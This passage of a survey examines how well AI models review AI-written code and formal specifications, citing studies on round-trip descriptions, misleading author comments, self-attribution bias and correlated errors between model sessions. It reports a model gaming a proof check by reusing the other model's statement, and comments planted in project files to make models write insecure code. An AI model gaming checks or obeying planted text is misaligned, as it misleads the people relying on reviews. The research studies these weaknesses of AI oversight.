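*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest test of whether the round trip is worth doing, though it studied formal specifications instead of ordinary code. Its benchmark has 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal statement in one of four languages. In about a third of the pairs, the formal statement is a harmless rewrite of the original, such as a double negation, so a judge can't do well just by detecting edits.

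In the round trip, Claude Haiku 4.5 described the formal statement without seeing the requirement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the description with the requirement. In the direct comparison, Sonnet saw the requirement and the formal statement together. A second version of the direct comparison also gave Sonnet the list of harmless rewrites and common errors that it had in the round trip. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives matching and mismatched pairs equal weight.

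| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Direct comparison with the list | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Round trip, judge also sees the formal statement | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Round trip | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

The round trip did best in all four languages, scoring 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the direct comparison with the list. Most of the gain came from fewer false rejections. On Lean, false rejections fell from about 30% to 13%, but false acceptances rose from about 4% to 12%. That trade is worth making when most of the work is correct, but not when a missed error could kill somebody.

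When Amster and colleagues let Haiku, the describing model, see the requirement, the share of mismatches the system caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. This is fairly direct evidence that a model that knows the requirement reads it into the text it describes.

The advantage depended on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on Lean, the round trip reached 82% balanced accuracy, compared with 55% for the direct comparison with the list. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other in every language. These tests used the weaker version of the round trip, in which the judge is also given the formal statement, so the other version might have helped Gemini more. Still, a team with a very good model may gain little from the extra step.

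Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, in *Mathesis* (2025), in which the round trip did worse than direct comparison. DeepSeek-V3 judged Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. Its F1 was 0.65 with the round trip and 0.85 with direct comparison.

The kind of error may explain part of the disagreement. *claimcheck* created its errors by applying fixed rules, and in Isabelle and Rocq more than four fifths of them were simple negations, which are easy to spot. The tests in those two languages therefore mostly measure whether a judge tolerates harmless rewrites. *Mathesis* used errors that models had made themselves, which are closer to what a reviewer faces. But it also used older judges, and nobody seems to have run a similar comparison on ordinary code.

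### Comparing clause by clause

The second model can compare the two texts clause by clause instead of giving one overall verdict. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) had a model split both texts into clauses and check that every clause of the requirement appears in the description and that the description contains nothing extra. These checks are the forward and backward traces of a requirements review, applied to two English texts. The model gives a score from −1 to 1, and the system averages eight scores and rejects anything with an average below 0.6.

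One example is a requirement for a Java list that, after an insertion at a valid index, the element at that index should be the inserted one. A formal version covered only indexes "less than the list size before the insertion", which leaves out insertion at the end of the list, where the index equals the size. The comparison revealed the difference and gave a score of 0.525.

Liu and colleagues compared several methods by the chance that a correct formal version scores higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5:

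| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.622 |
| Simple round trip | 0.610 |
| Clause by clause, without the surrounding code and documentation | 0.618 |
| Clause by clause, with them | 0.659 |

The simple round trip did slightly worse than the direct comparison. It also did worse in *Mathesis*, by a much larger margin. Comparing clauses helped only when the model also had the method's signature and documentation, which the direct comparison had too. None of the four results is good enough for a final verdict, so Liu and colleagues combine the score with automated tests.

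### What a description can lose

A round trip can't find a fault that the description omits. Cao and colleagues checked 400 descriptions by hand and judged 70.3% correct, 24.0% partly correct and 5.8% wrong. The partly correct ones captured the main behaviour but left out or blurred an important detail. That did little harm when CodeRSA was ranking programs, but a reviewer may need that detail. For example, a description of the shop's code exposes the R1 fault only if it includes the words "order date".

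*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) uses such losses on purpose to create faulty programs for testing. GPT-4o-mini described 40 functions from real Python projects and then wrote new code from its own descriptions. In one example, the original function looked for certain punctuation marks, the description didn't specify which, and the new function looked for different ones. Even when the prompt asked for precise descriptions, only 2% of the new programs were indistinguishable from the original in the tests. About two thirds ran but behaved differently, and the rest failed to run. Some of these failures occurred because the model lacked context when writing the new code, so they overstate how much the descriptions left out.

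Models may also describe what the code was meant to do rather than what it does. The generic program in Cao and colleagues' example multiplies any two numbers, but the model described it as multiplying "two numbers, one even and one odd", apparently because of the names of the inputs. In Liu and colleagues' list example, one formal version had an extra parenthesis and wouldn't compile. Another could crash if the inserted element was `null`, Java's value for "nothing". The comparison gave both versions a perfect score, and only the automated checks caught the errors.

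The instructions to the describing model can reduce these problems. Cao and colleagues told the model to describe only what the code does, not to guess the intended task, and to include details such as ordering and special return values. For the shop, the prompt could ask which date the code counts from, which amount it refunds and what it stores after a refusal. Those questions should come from a general checklist, because questions based on R1 to R3 would tell the model what to expect.

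Precise descriptions don't help much if the instruction is vague. Suppose the shop had asked only for "refunds on returns within 30 days". The order date and the list price in the description of its code wouldn't contradict that instruction, so a judge looking for contradictions would pass it. A comparison in both directions would show that the two details were missing from the instruction. The reviewer still couldn't decide whether they were right, but it could ask the shop.

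## How does the author's account reach the reviewer through the code?

A reviewer that never sees the conversation can still read the author's opinion of the work in the comments, names, change descriptions and tests, which the author also writes. *Author framing* is any claim about the work that reaches the reviewer this way. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such claims often changed a model's verdict, mostly by changing how readily it reported faults and rarely by making it better at finding them.

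### Where the claims appear

The shop's returns program contains one such claim, the comment about operations. Suppose its author had also supplied the other material in this table:

| Channel | What the author writes | What a reviewer may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | "30 days from the order date, agreed with operations" | The shop approved an exception to R1 |
| Docstring | "Refund a return made within the 30-day window" | The code follows R1, which also mentions 30 days |
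| Name | `amount_paid = order.list_price` | The code refunds the amount paid, as R2 requires |
| Commit or pull-request text | "Implements R1 to R3" | The code records refusals somewhere |
| Report of an earlier check | "Security scan passed" | Somebody has already checked the refunds |
| Bundled tests | "12 tests passed" | The results match the requirements |

The reviewer can check some of these claims against the code. For instance, the variable `amount_paid` is assigned the list price on the same line. But the code can't show whether operations agreed to the order date, so a careful reviewer would report that the code departs from R1 and that the agreement could not be verified.

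Longer explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Zhao and colleagues point out that a confident but flawed justification can sway a judge that skims for conclusions instead of verifying the evidence. A pull request with three good paragraphs on the order date could also make the date look like the only difficult decision and draw attention away from the refund.

Leaving this text out of the reviewer's prompt may not be enough. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes review agents that can search a project's files and read its history with git commands. An agent with that access can find the author's commit messages itself.

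### Comments and names

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, gave models a task description and a program, much as a specification-only reviewer would get, and asked whether the program was correct. They used 200 correct and 200 incorrect human-written programs in each of five languages, with the existing comments removed. They then changed the programs in ways that did not affect what they did. One change added the comment "Correct code", another added comments that described the task wrongly, and a third replaced the variable names with 24 random letters.

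The table shows false acceptance and then false rejection for the Python programs, in percent:

| Model | No change | "Correct code" | Wrong description | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9 / 15.3 | 49.0 / 7.8 | 17.5 / 39.5 | 44.6 / 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5 / 20.3 | 48.2 / 11.9 | 23.5 / 31.2 | 48.2 / 15.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3 / 35.8 | 34.7 / 17.2 | 14.5 / 51.3 | 31.0 / 27.0 |
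| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5 / 51.0 | 41.9 / 16.7 | 7.0 / 75.5 | 18.1 / 50.0 |

Two words of praise made all four models accept more wrong programs and reject fewer correct ones. The wrong descriptions had the opposite effect, so an outdated comment could cause a reviewer to reject correct code.

Asking the model to write test cases before judging the code helped only a little. With that prompt, the "Correct code" comment raised Gemini's false acceptances by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. These models are old, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their size.

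### More lenient or less able

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 faulty programs and 100 correct ones, and fails 70 of the faulty ones and 40 of the correct ones. With a reassuring description attached, it fails 50 and 20. It has become more lenient, but it separates the two groups as well as before, since the difference is still 30. If it had failed 50 of the faulty programs and still 40 of the correct ones, the description would have damaged its judgement. A simple measure of this ability is:

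discrimination = recall − false rejection rate

By this measure, the "Correct code" comment lowered GPT-4o's discrimination from 47.8 to 43.2 points but raised Llama's from 32.5 to 41.4. Llama's rose because it had been rejecting half of the correct programs, and the comment led it to reject fewer of them.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found a similar pattern with newer models. They asked eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether functions contained a security flaw. The code stayed the same while the text around it changed in one of three ways:

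- It attributed the code to, for example, a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer.
- It reported a good or bad result from an earlier check.
- It presented the task differently, for instance as confirming that the code followed guidelines or as looking for violations.

The gap in recall between the reassuring and the alarming version averaged 33.2% for the presentation of the task, 23.5% for the earlier check and 18.4% for the author. These gaps are relative to the model's normal recall, so a model that normally finds 60% of the flaws, and whose recall differs by 20 points between the two versions, has a gap of 33%.

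The largest of the three effects comes from the review's instructions, which are usually written by whoever sets up the review rather than by the author. In one of the reassuring versions, the reviewer was told that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly. A team could easily put something like that in a review prompt without meaning to discourage findings.

Across 435 flawed C and C++ functions and their 435 repaired versions, the false-alarm rate rose by about one percentage point for each point gained in recall. Precision stayed between 49% and 55%, close to the 50% that flagging functions at random would give. The models were therefore poor at telling flawed functions from repaired ones, regardless of the text.

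The direction of the effect also varied. GPT 5.2 reported more flaws when it read that a principal security engineer had written the code, as though the claim were a reason to distrust the code. In nine cases it reported a flaw only after reading the claim, but it fully identified the real flaw in just two of them.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested a blunter claim, that the code had no flaw of the relevant type, on 247 flawed files and 250 repaired ones. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a flaw in 97.4% of the flawed files and 95.7% of the repaired ones, so it barely distinguished them. When the prompt included the claim, those figures fell to 75.5% and 54.9%. The model missed about another fifth of the flaws, but the gap between the two rates grew from under 2 percentage points to over 20. Perhaps naming the type of flaw helped the model know what to look for. GPT-4o-mini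 got no such benefit, and its detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%.

### Reassurance and alarm

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that false alarms and false reassurances don't mislead a reviewer equally. The two should mislead it about equally if a claim only made it more or less willing to report faults. Liu and Gao gave models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, and others wrongly described a safety check as present or missing. They compared the false notes with true ones about the same operations.

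The model deepseek-chat found 64% of the flawed functions when the notes gave a false reassurance, compared with 75% when the notes were true. It correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions when the notes raised a false alarm, compared with 67% when they were true. The false alarm led it to look for the supposedly missing check, and it found the check. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances.

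Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis before testing seven more models. On average, false reassurances moved verdicts 11 points towards the note's claim, and false alarms moved them 6 points away from it. In four of the seven models, false reassurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 points. The exception was Kimi K2.6, which flagged most functions regardless of the notes.

The models seem to have been able to check the reassurances. When deepseek-chat had to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. In an ordinary review, it mostly didn't check them. The comment "Agreed with operations" could have the same effect on a reviewer of the returns program, by making the date seem settled. The comment "check whether this should be the delivery date" would probably help the reviewer find the fault.

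### A null result for comments

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that reassuring comments had no clear effect on whether models detected security flaws. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one flaw, and had eight models review them both without comments and with comments claiming, for example, that somebody had already audited the code. Detection changed by at most five points for any model, and no change was statistically significant. Truthful comments that pointed out the flaw raised detection by at most three points among the five commercial models.

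Thornton still counts 28 cases, under three prompts, in which a model missed a flaw in code with a reassuring comment. With the plain prompt, the commercial models missed 14 flaws in the commented code that they had found in the bare code. But they also found 13 that they had missed in the bare code, so most of these cases may be ordinary variation between runs.

Thornton's result is reassuring for flaws that are easy to recognise in the code. Standard scanning tools could detect every flaw in his programs, and the commercial models found 89% to 96% of them without comments. Shahriar and colleagues found that claims about the author shifted detection by about 17 points for flaws that require reasoning about a program's state, and about 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The shop's R1 fault has no suspicious pattern. Thornton also didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell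 from his experiment whether comments changed how the models treated correct code.

### When the author's tests pass

Suppose the shop's author includes this test:

```python
def test_refund():
    order = Order(order_date=date(2026, 3, 1),
                  delivery_date=date(2026, 3, 1),
                  list_price=80, amount_paid=80)
    assert handle_return(order, date(2026, 3, 15)) == 80
```

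The expected result is correct, and the program passes. But the test can't expose the wrong date or the wrong refund, because the parcel arrives on the day of the order and the customer pays full price. The author might also include a test written from the code, like the earlier one, which the program passes because the test and the program contain the same misreading of R1.

Some arithmetic shows how little such a pass is worth. Suppose authors misread R1 in 20% of programs, and their own tests pass whether or not they misread it. After the tests pass, the chance of a misreading is still 20%. Now suppose somebody else writes tests from the specification, and these catch a misreading 70% of the time and never fail a correct program. If the program passes them, the chance of a misreading falls to:

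(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) ≈ 7%

A hundred more tests from the author would leave the figure at 20%, although they might rule out crashes and other faults. A bundled test that fails is more informative, because the author had a strong reason to make it pass.

Nobody seems to have measured how much a passing test from the author sways a model reviewer. The nearest evidence comes from Shahriar and colleagues, who told models that code had passed, or had not passed, its "pre-merge security checks". On the C and C++ functions, recall averaged about 12 points lower with "passed" than with "did not pass", and false alarms about 13 points lower. Much of that gap came from the effect of "did not pass". In five of the models, "passed" changed recall by about 4 points from the neutral prompt, compared with 11 for an explicit verdict of "SAFE". A file of tests might be more persuasive than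 one sentence, since it also gives examples of what the author thinks the requirement means.

### Removing the claims or doubting them

Commit messages and pull-request text are the easiest to remove, because the program runs without them. In tests with deliberately misleading descriptions, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that removing this text restored detection in every affected case.

The evidence on removing comments is less clear. When Thornton removed misleading comments, detection rose from 94.0% to 96.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 91.9% to 95.9% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 93.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek. Thornton advises against removal because it discards useful context. His figures don't really support that reason, since the comments he removed were false and DeepSeek had scored the same 89.0% on code without comments.

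Neutral renaming can make models more lenient, as random names did in 80% of cases in Moon and colleagues' experiment. It could also remove the evidence that a specification-only reviewer needs most. For example, if a tool renames `list_price` to `v2`, the evidence of the R2 fault is gone. Renaming only the variables that the author invented, and keeping the shop's own field names, would be safer.

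A team can withhold the author's tests until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. This takes little effort, but its benefit is unproven. When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat judge the code before it saw the analyser's notes, its detection rate when the notes were falsely reassuring rose by only about five points. Judging first did help the model use true notes, which otherwise barely improved its accuracy.

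Telling the reviewer to distrust the claims has given mixed results. In Thornton's experiment, an instruction to treat all comments as untrusted reduced the missed flaws associated with reassuring comments from 14 to 4. Liu and Gao presented the reassurances as claims to verify, and detection rose by 18 points in their first test but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could easily be chance. When Shahriar and colleagues told models to ignore deliberately misleading metadata, the instruction helped some models, barely affected others and made Claude slightly worse.

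Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. In Liu and Gao's final test, one call to the model compared each note with the code, and the reviewer then saw which notes the code contradicted. Detection under false reassurances rose from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat and from 78% to 84% for Qwen-Plus, though the Qwen-Plus increase was not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of calls.

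### When a comment states a real constraint

Removing claims also removes true ones. When Liu and Gao left out the analyser's reassurances, deepseek-chat's recall fell by 10 points in the cases where those reassurances were correct.

Suppose a later version of the returns program adjusts the delivery time by an hour, under the comment "courier times are in UTC, shop dates are local". A reviewer who can't see the comment may report the adjustment as a mistake. If an agent then deletes the adjustment, a parcel that arrives half an hour after midnight in winter will count as delivered the day before, and the customer will lose a day of the return window. Removing comments before review also prevents the reviewer from reporting a false comment, which is a defect because it will mislead the next programmer.

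Reviewing the code twice, first without comments and then with them, can limit these drawbacks. Thornton combined the findings from two such reviews and recovered 20 of 57 missed flaws. A second attempt of any kind would probably have recovered some, though, and he didn't count the extra false alarms.

The second review needs a rule for when a comment can overturn a finding. According to *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), the security tool Codex Security treats text in a project as data and drops a finding only on evidence from the source code. That rule is too strict for the courier's time zone, because the source code may not settle it. The courier's documentation would, and once somebody has checked it, the constraint belongs in the specification, like any other agreed change.

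## Is a fresh instance of the author model an independent reviewer?

A fresh instance of the author model starts without the author's conversation, but it has the same weights, the numbers set during training. Models tend to rate work more generously when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier reply, and a fresh session removes most of that effect. But it can't stop the model from misreading a requirement the same way twice. In a 2026 experiment with medical images, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even in a fresh session that didn't reveal which model had made them.

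### Rating its own patch

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge work differently when it seems to be their own. In one test, models wrote patches (code changes) for real software problems and then rated how correct the patches were. The researchers varied where the patch appeared:

- in a new conversation, as part of the user's message
- in the model's previous reply, followed by a request to rate it
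- in the same reply as the rating

They then calculated the chance that a patch that passed the official tests got a higher rating than one that failed. Guessing would give 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the figure was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Its ratings of wrong patches rose more than its ratings of correct ones.

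The effect could be larger when the code was insecure. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in project files to get models to write insecure code, and kept the patches where this worked. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

Telling the model who wrote the patch made much less difference. When the patch was in the user's message, saying that the model itself or another model had written it usually changed the model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. So a team doesn't need to hide from a fresh reviewer that the same model wrote the code. Allowing the model to reason for longer didn't reliably reduce the bias.

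On code, the bias was much weaker when a model rated another model's patch, even if the patch appeared in the rating model's own previous reply. A same-session reviewer tested only on other models' patches will therefore look more reliable than it will be on its own.

Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and didn't test the long sessions in which coding agents usually work. The 0.99 overstates how well fresh reviewers perform, because the failing patches here were probably easier to recognise than the wrong Django changes that Shen and colleagues' reviewers often accepted.

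### Correcting its own mistakes

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar effect when models had to correct an error. The benchmark places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measures how often the model reaches the right answer. The *blind spot* is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's reply:

blind spot = 1 − accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message

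These are the results for two Claude models:

| Model | Tasks | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Very simple | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| | School mathematics | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| | Harder mathematics | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Very simple | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| | School mathematics | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
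| | Harder mathematics | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 could correct almost every simple error, but fewer than half when the errors appeared in its own reply. This gap varied widely and was largest on different tasks for the two models.

The benchmark supplies the errors, so these figures measure the effect of where an error appears. They don't show whether a model is worse at noticing mistakes it would make itself. A fresh session moves the work into the user's message, where both models did better on all three sets.

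### Accepting somebody else's fix

Models don't seem to resist a correct fix to their own work. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used writing tasks whose rules a program can check, such as using only capital letters or avoiding commas. Four models wrote drafts that broke a rule. For each draft, the researchers found an edit that, according to the program, fixed the problem and broke no other rule. They then asked two models whether to accept the edit: the model that wrote the draft, still in its own conversation, and a model from a different family, in a new conversation.

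Across 85 drafts, author models rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points fewer rejections by author models to 2.7 points more. When author models rejected an edit, the stated reason was nearly always an alleged flaw in it. In one case, the stated reason was that adding a required name had spoiled a limerick's rhymes.

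Guey and Bougault point out a weakness in their comparison. All four author models rejected about 15% of the edits, but the rate for the models they were compared with ranged from 9% to 44%. A strict comparison model could hide an author model's reluctance to change its own work. The experiment also didn't include a fresh session of the author model, so it can't show what a fresh session changes.

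This result is consistent with the other two because the tasks are different. Khullar and colleagues asked the model to recognise that its patch was wrong, whereas here somebody had already found the problem and written the fix. The model that wrote the shop's returns program might rate its own code highly and still accept a correction that replaces `list_price` with the amount paid.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

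Two parties have *correlated errors* if they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Engineers studied this problem decades ago because of *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

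In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in full in January 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities, who didn't communicate with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers ran the versions on a million random inputs. Each program was extremely reliable by itself, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

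Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

Like fresh sessions, the students had not seen one another's reasoning, so exposure to it can't explain why their programs failed together.

### Why difficult requirements matter

Eckhardt and Lee gave a theoretical reason to expect this, which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) summarise in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. People working from the same specification face the same difficult parts, and those with similar training tend to misread them in similar ways.

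A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose nobody ever misreads half of the requirements, and each reader misreads each of the others 20% of the time. The average reader then misreads 10% of all requirements. If two readers' mistakes had nothing to do with each other, both would misread:

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

But all their mistakes fall in the difficult half, so the true figure is:

(0.5 × 0 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.20 × 0.20) = 2%

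The readers fail together twice as often as their average rates suggest, though neither has influenced the other. In general, for two readers who find the same things difficult:

chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across requirements

Here, both terms are 1%. The variance is zero only if every requirement is equally difficult. If the author has misread a requirement, it must be one of the difficult ones, so the reviewer has a 20% chance of misreading it too.

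Two sessions of one model could do worse than this. Suppose the model always misreads the same tenth of the requirements and never misreads the others. Its average is still 10%, but a second session repeats every mistake. A different model, on the other hand, might find different requirements difficult. In each row of this table, the author and the reviewer both misread 10 of 100 requirements on average:

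| What the reviewer finds difficult | Requirements both misread |
|---|---|
| The half that the author finds easy | 0 |
| Requirements unrelated to those the author finds difficult | 1 |
| The same half as the author, with mistakes that vary between sessions | 2 |
| The same tenth as the author, every time | 10 |

A fresh session of the author model presumably falls between the last two rows. A second model helps only to the extent that it finds different requirements difficult than the author model does.

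### Coding agents as the programmers

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and had each write the missile program from the original specification. The 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests then ran on a million random inputs.

More than half of the programs never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. When Ron and colleagues analyzed the Python, Rust and Pascal programs separately, each group had exactly 419 shared failures, which suggests that one mistake caused most of them.

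That mistake was probably geometric. Part of the program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one. The agents that made this mistake used different tools and languages. Some of the other failures came from ambiguous wording in the specification.

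Switching to a different agent tool reduced identical failures only a little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%).

Ron and colleagues also simulated majority votes among every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The drop was this large partly because one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting removed that program's rare mistakes, but 32% of the groups still failed on at least one input, in most cases probably because two of the three programs had the same fault.

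Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. They counted how many tests each pair of programs failed together and compared this with the number expected by chance:

expected shared failures = failures of program A × failures of program B / number of tests

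If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, chance alone would give one shared failure. On average, 65.9% of pairs had significantly more shared failures than expected by chance. On tests of unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, the figure was 71.8%. The researchers chose contest problems partly because their specifications are precise, so ambiguous specifications are unlikely to explain most of the excess.

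Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the gain it would bring if failures were independent. With programs from different models, it achieved 44%. Still, groups from a single model solved more problems overall (94% against 91%), probably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that passed the entry tests, and model quality mattered more than variety.

Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the instructions given to models writing programs barely affected which tests the programs failed, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Telling a fresh session to be a sceptical senior engineer therefore probably does not make it much more independent, though a role might affect a reviewer's work differently from a programmer's.

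### Accepting its own errors in a fresh session

The programming experiments show that models make the same mistakes, but not that a reviewer then accepts them. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested whether reviewers accept such mistakes, using questions about medical images. Six small models answered the questions, and each then judged wrong answers from all six. Every judgement took place in a fresh session, and the researchers didn't tell the judging model which model had written the answer.

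All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. After the researchers adjusted for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing their errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the model's own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

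When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it still repeated the error or made a compatible one in 79% of cases. Similarly, if a test writer uses the same model as the author, hiding the code prevents it from copying the author's mistake, but the test writer may still make the same mistake on its own.

The experiment differs greatly from code review. Reading a scan depends on what a model can see, and a model that can't make out a small fracture will probably miss it every time. The models were also small, and larger ones might repeat their errors less often. But the experiment separates the two possible problems, because the fresh session and hidden authorship rule out most of the effect that Khullar and colleagues measured.

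Jin and colleagues had some success with a narrower question. When the model's second answer disagreed with its first, they turned the disagreement into a small visual question that would settle it, which a fresh session answered without seeing either answer. The check overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones.

A reviewer of code can often do better, by running the code to settle the narrow question. If two sessions disagree about whether the shop's code follows R1, they can run it on an order delivered nine days after purchase and see whether it refuses the return on day 35. The model's weights don't affect the result of that run, but they still affect the expected result, which comes from the model's reading of R1.

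### When agreement proves nothing

Two sessions may also agree because one copied from the other, or because both started from the same notes. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) gives examples of both from clinical trials. One model turned a trial's eligibility rules into a formal specification, and a second model wrote a program to apply the rules. Dafny's verifier then tried to prove that the program satisfied the specification.

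At first, both models received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. The proof succeeded immediately for 50 of 52 trials. This is almost no evidence that the models had understood the rules, because if the list gave the wrong minimum age, both would have used it and the proof would still have succeeded.

Maji then had each model read the original text itself. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the proof succeeded for only 59.3% of the 91 trials that could be compared, and the two readings contradicted each other in 26.4%. So two sessions of one model don't always read a text the same way. Part of the disagreement probably came from the instructions, which told one role to follow the wording literally and the other to work out what the trial's designers meant. Maji also had no correct answers to compare with, so some agreements may have been shared misreadings.

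In another pairing, the weaker GPT-4.1-nano wrote the programs. In one case, it avoided the work by calling the formal statement that the other model had written, so the proof compared the statement with itself and had to succeed. Not counting that case as agreement lowered the total from 13 of 91 trials (14.3%) to 12 (13.2%).

One case in 91 is rare, but the same thing could easily happen in ordinary code. Suppose the shop's author writes a helper function called `within_window`, which counts from the order date. A fresh reviewer writes a test of R1 and, to save effort, uses `within_window` to calculate the expected result. The test passes even if that date is wrong. A simple program can catch this by checking whether the reviewer's tests call the author's functions to calculate expected values. Maji used a similar check to find the shortcut.

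### Adding a different model

Song's follow-up to the Cross-Context Review experiment compared which planted errors different reviewers found. Overlap is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number found by at least one. If one review finds errors 1 to 4 and another finds errors 3 to 6, the overlap is two out of six, or 33%.

| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude, two fresh sessions | 52.2% |
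| Claude, fresh session and same session | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4, two fresh sessions | 59.3% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, fresh sessions | 46.1% |
| Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fresh sessions | 36.5% |

A fresh Claude session found many of the same errors as Claude working in the author's conversation, while other models found rather different ones. The overlap with Gemini may be lower partly because Gemini performed worse, since a reviewer that finds few errors can have only a few in common with another.

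Finding different errors should make a second review more useful. In the first run, one fresh Claude review of each artifact found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found:

56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%

Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 errors, or 42.7%, and the mixed pair's lead over them was statistically significant. Much of that lead may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, rather than from using a second model. A single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 errors. On the 29 artifacts with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, and that difference was not significant.

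The two models also missed many of the same errors. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their detections had been independent. According to Song, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found similar overlap in models' errors on multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways, so it is unclear whether better models will be more independent reviewers.

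The results also varied with the kind of work. On technical tutorials, every review by another model had a higher F1 score (30% to 42%) than every review by Claude (17% to 25%). On code, Claude's fresh session scored highest. These scores are averages over ten artifacts of each kind, so the pattern might not hold elsewhere.

A different model also raises some false alarms of its own. Song classified 187 of the 1,995 false positives from other models as gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool used by the author didn't exist. For example, a reviewer trained before a programming library's latest release may report correct new code as a mistake. A keyword program did the sorting, and nobody checked it.

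### Difference or ability

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in every combination of author and reviewer on 116 medium and hard programming problems. The reviewer received the problem and the program, couldn't run code, and had to return a final version of the program instead of a verdict. The setup was otherwise close to specification-only review.

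| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Fixed | Broken | Solved after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
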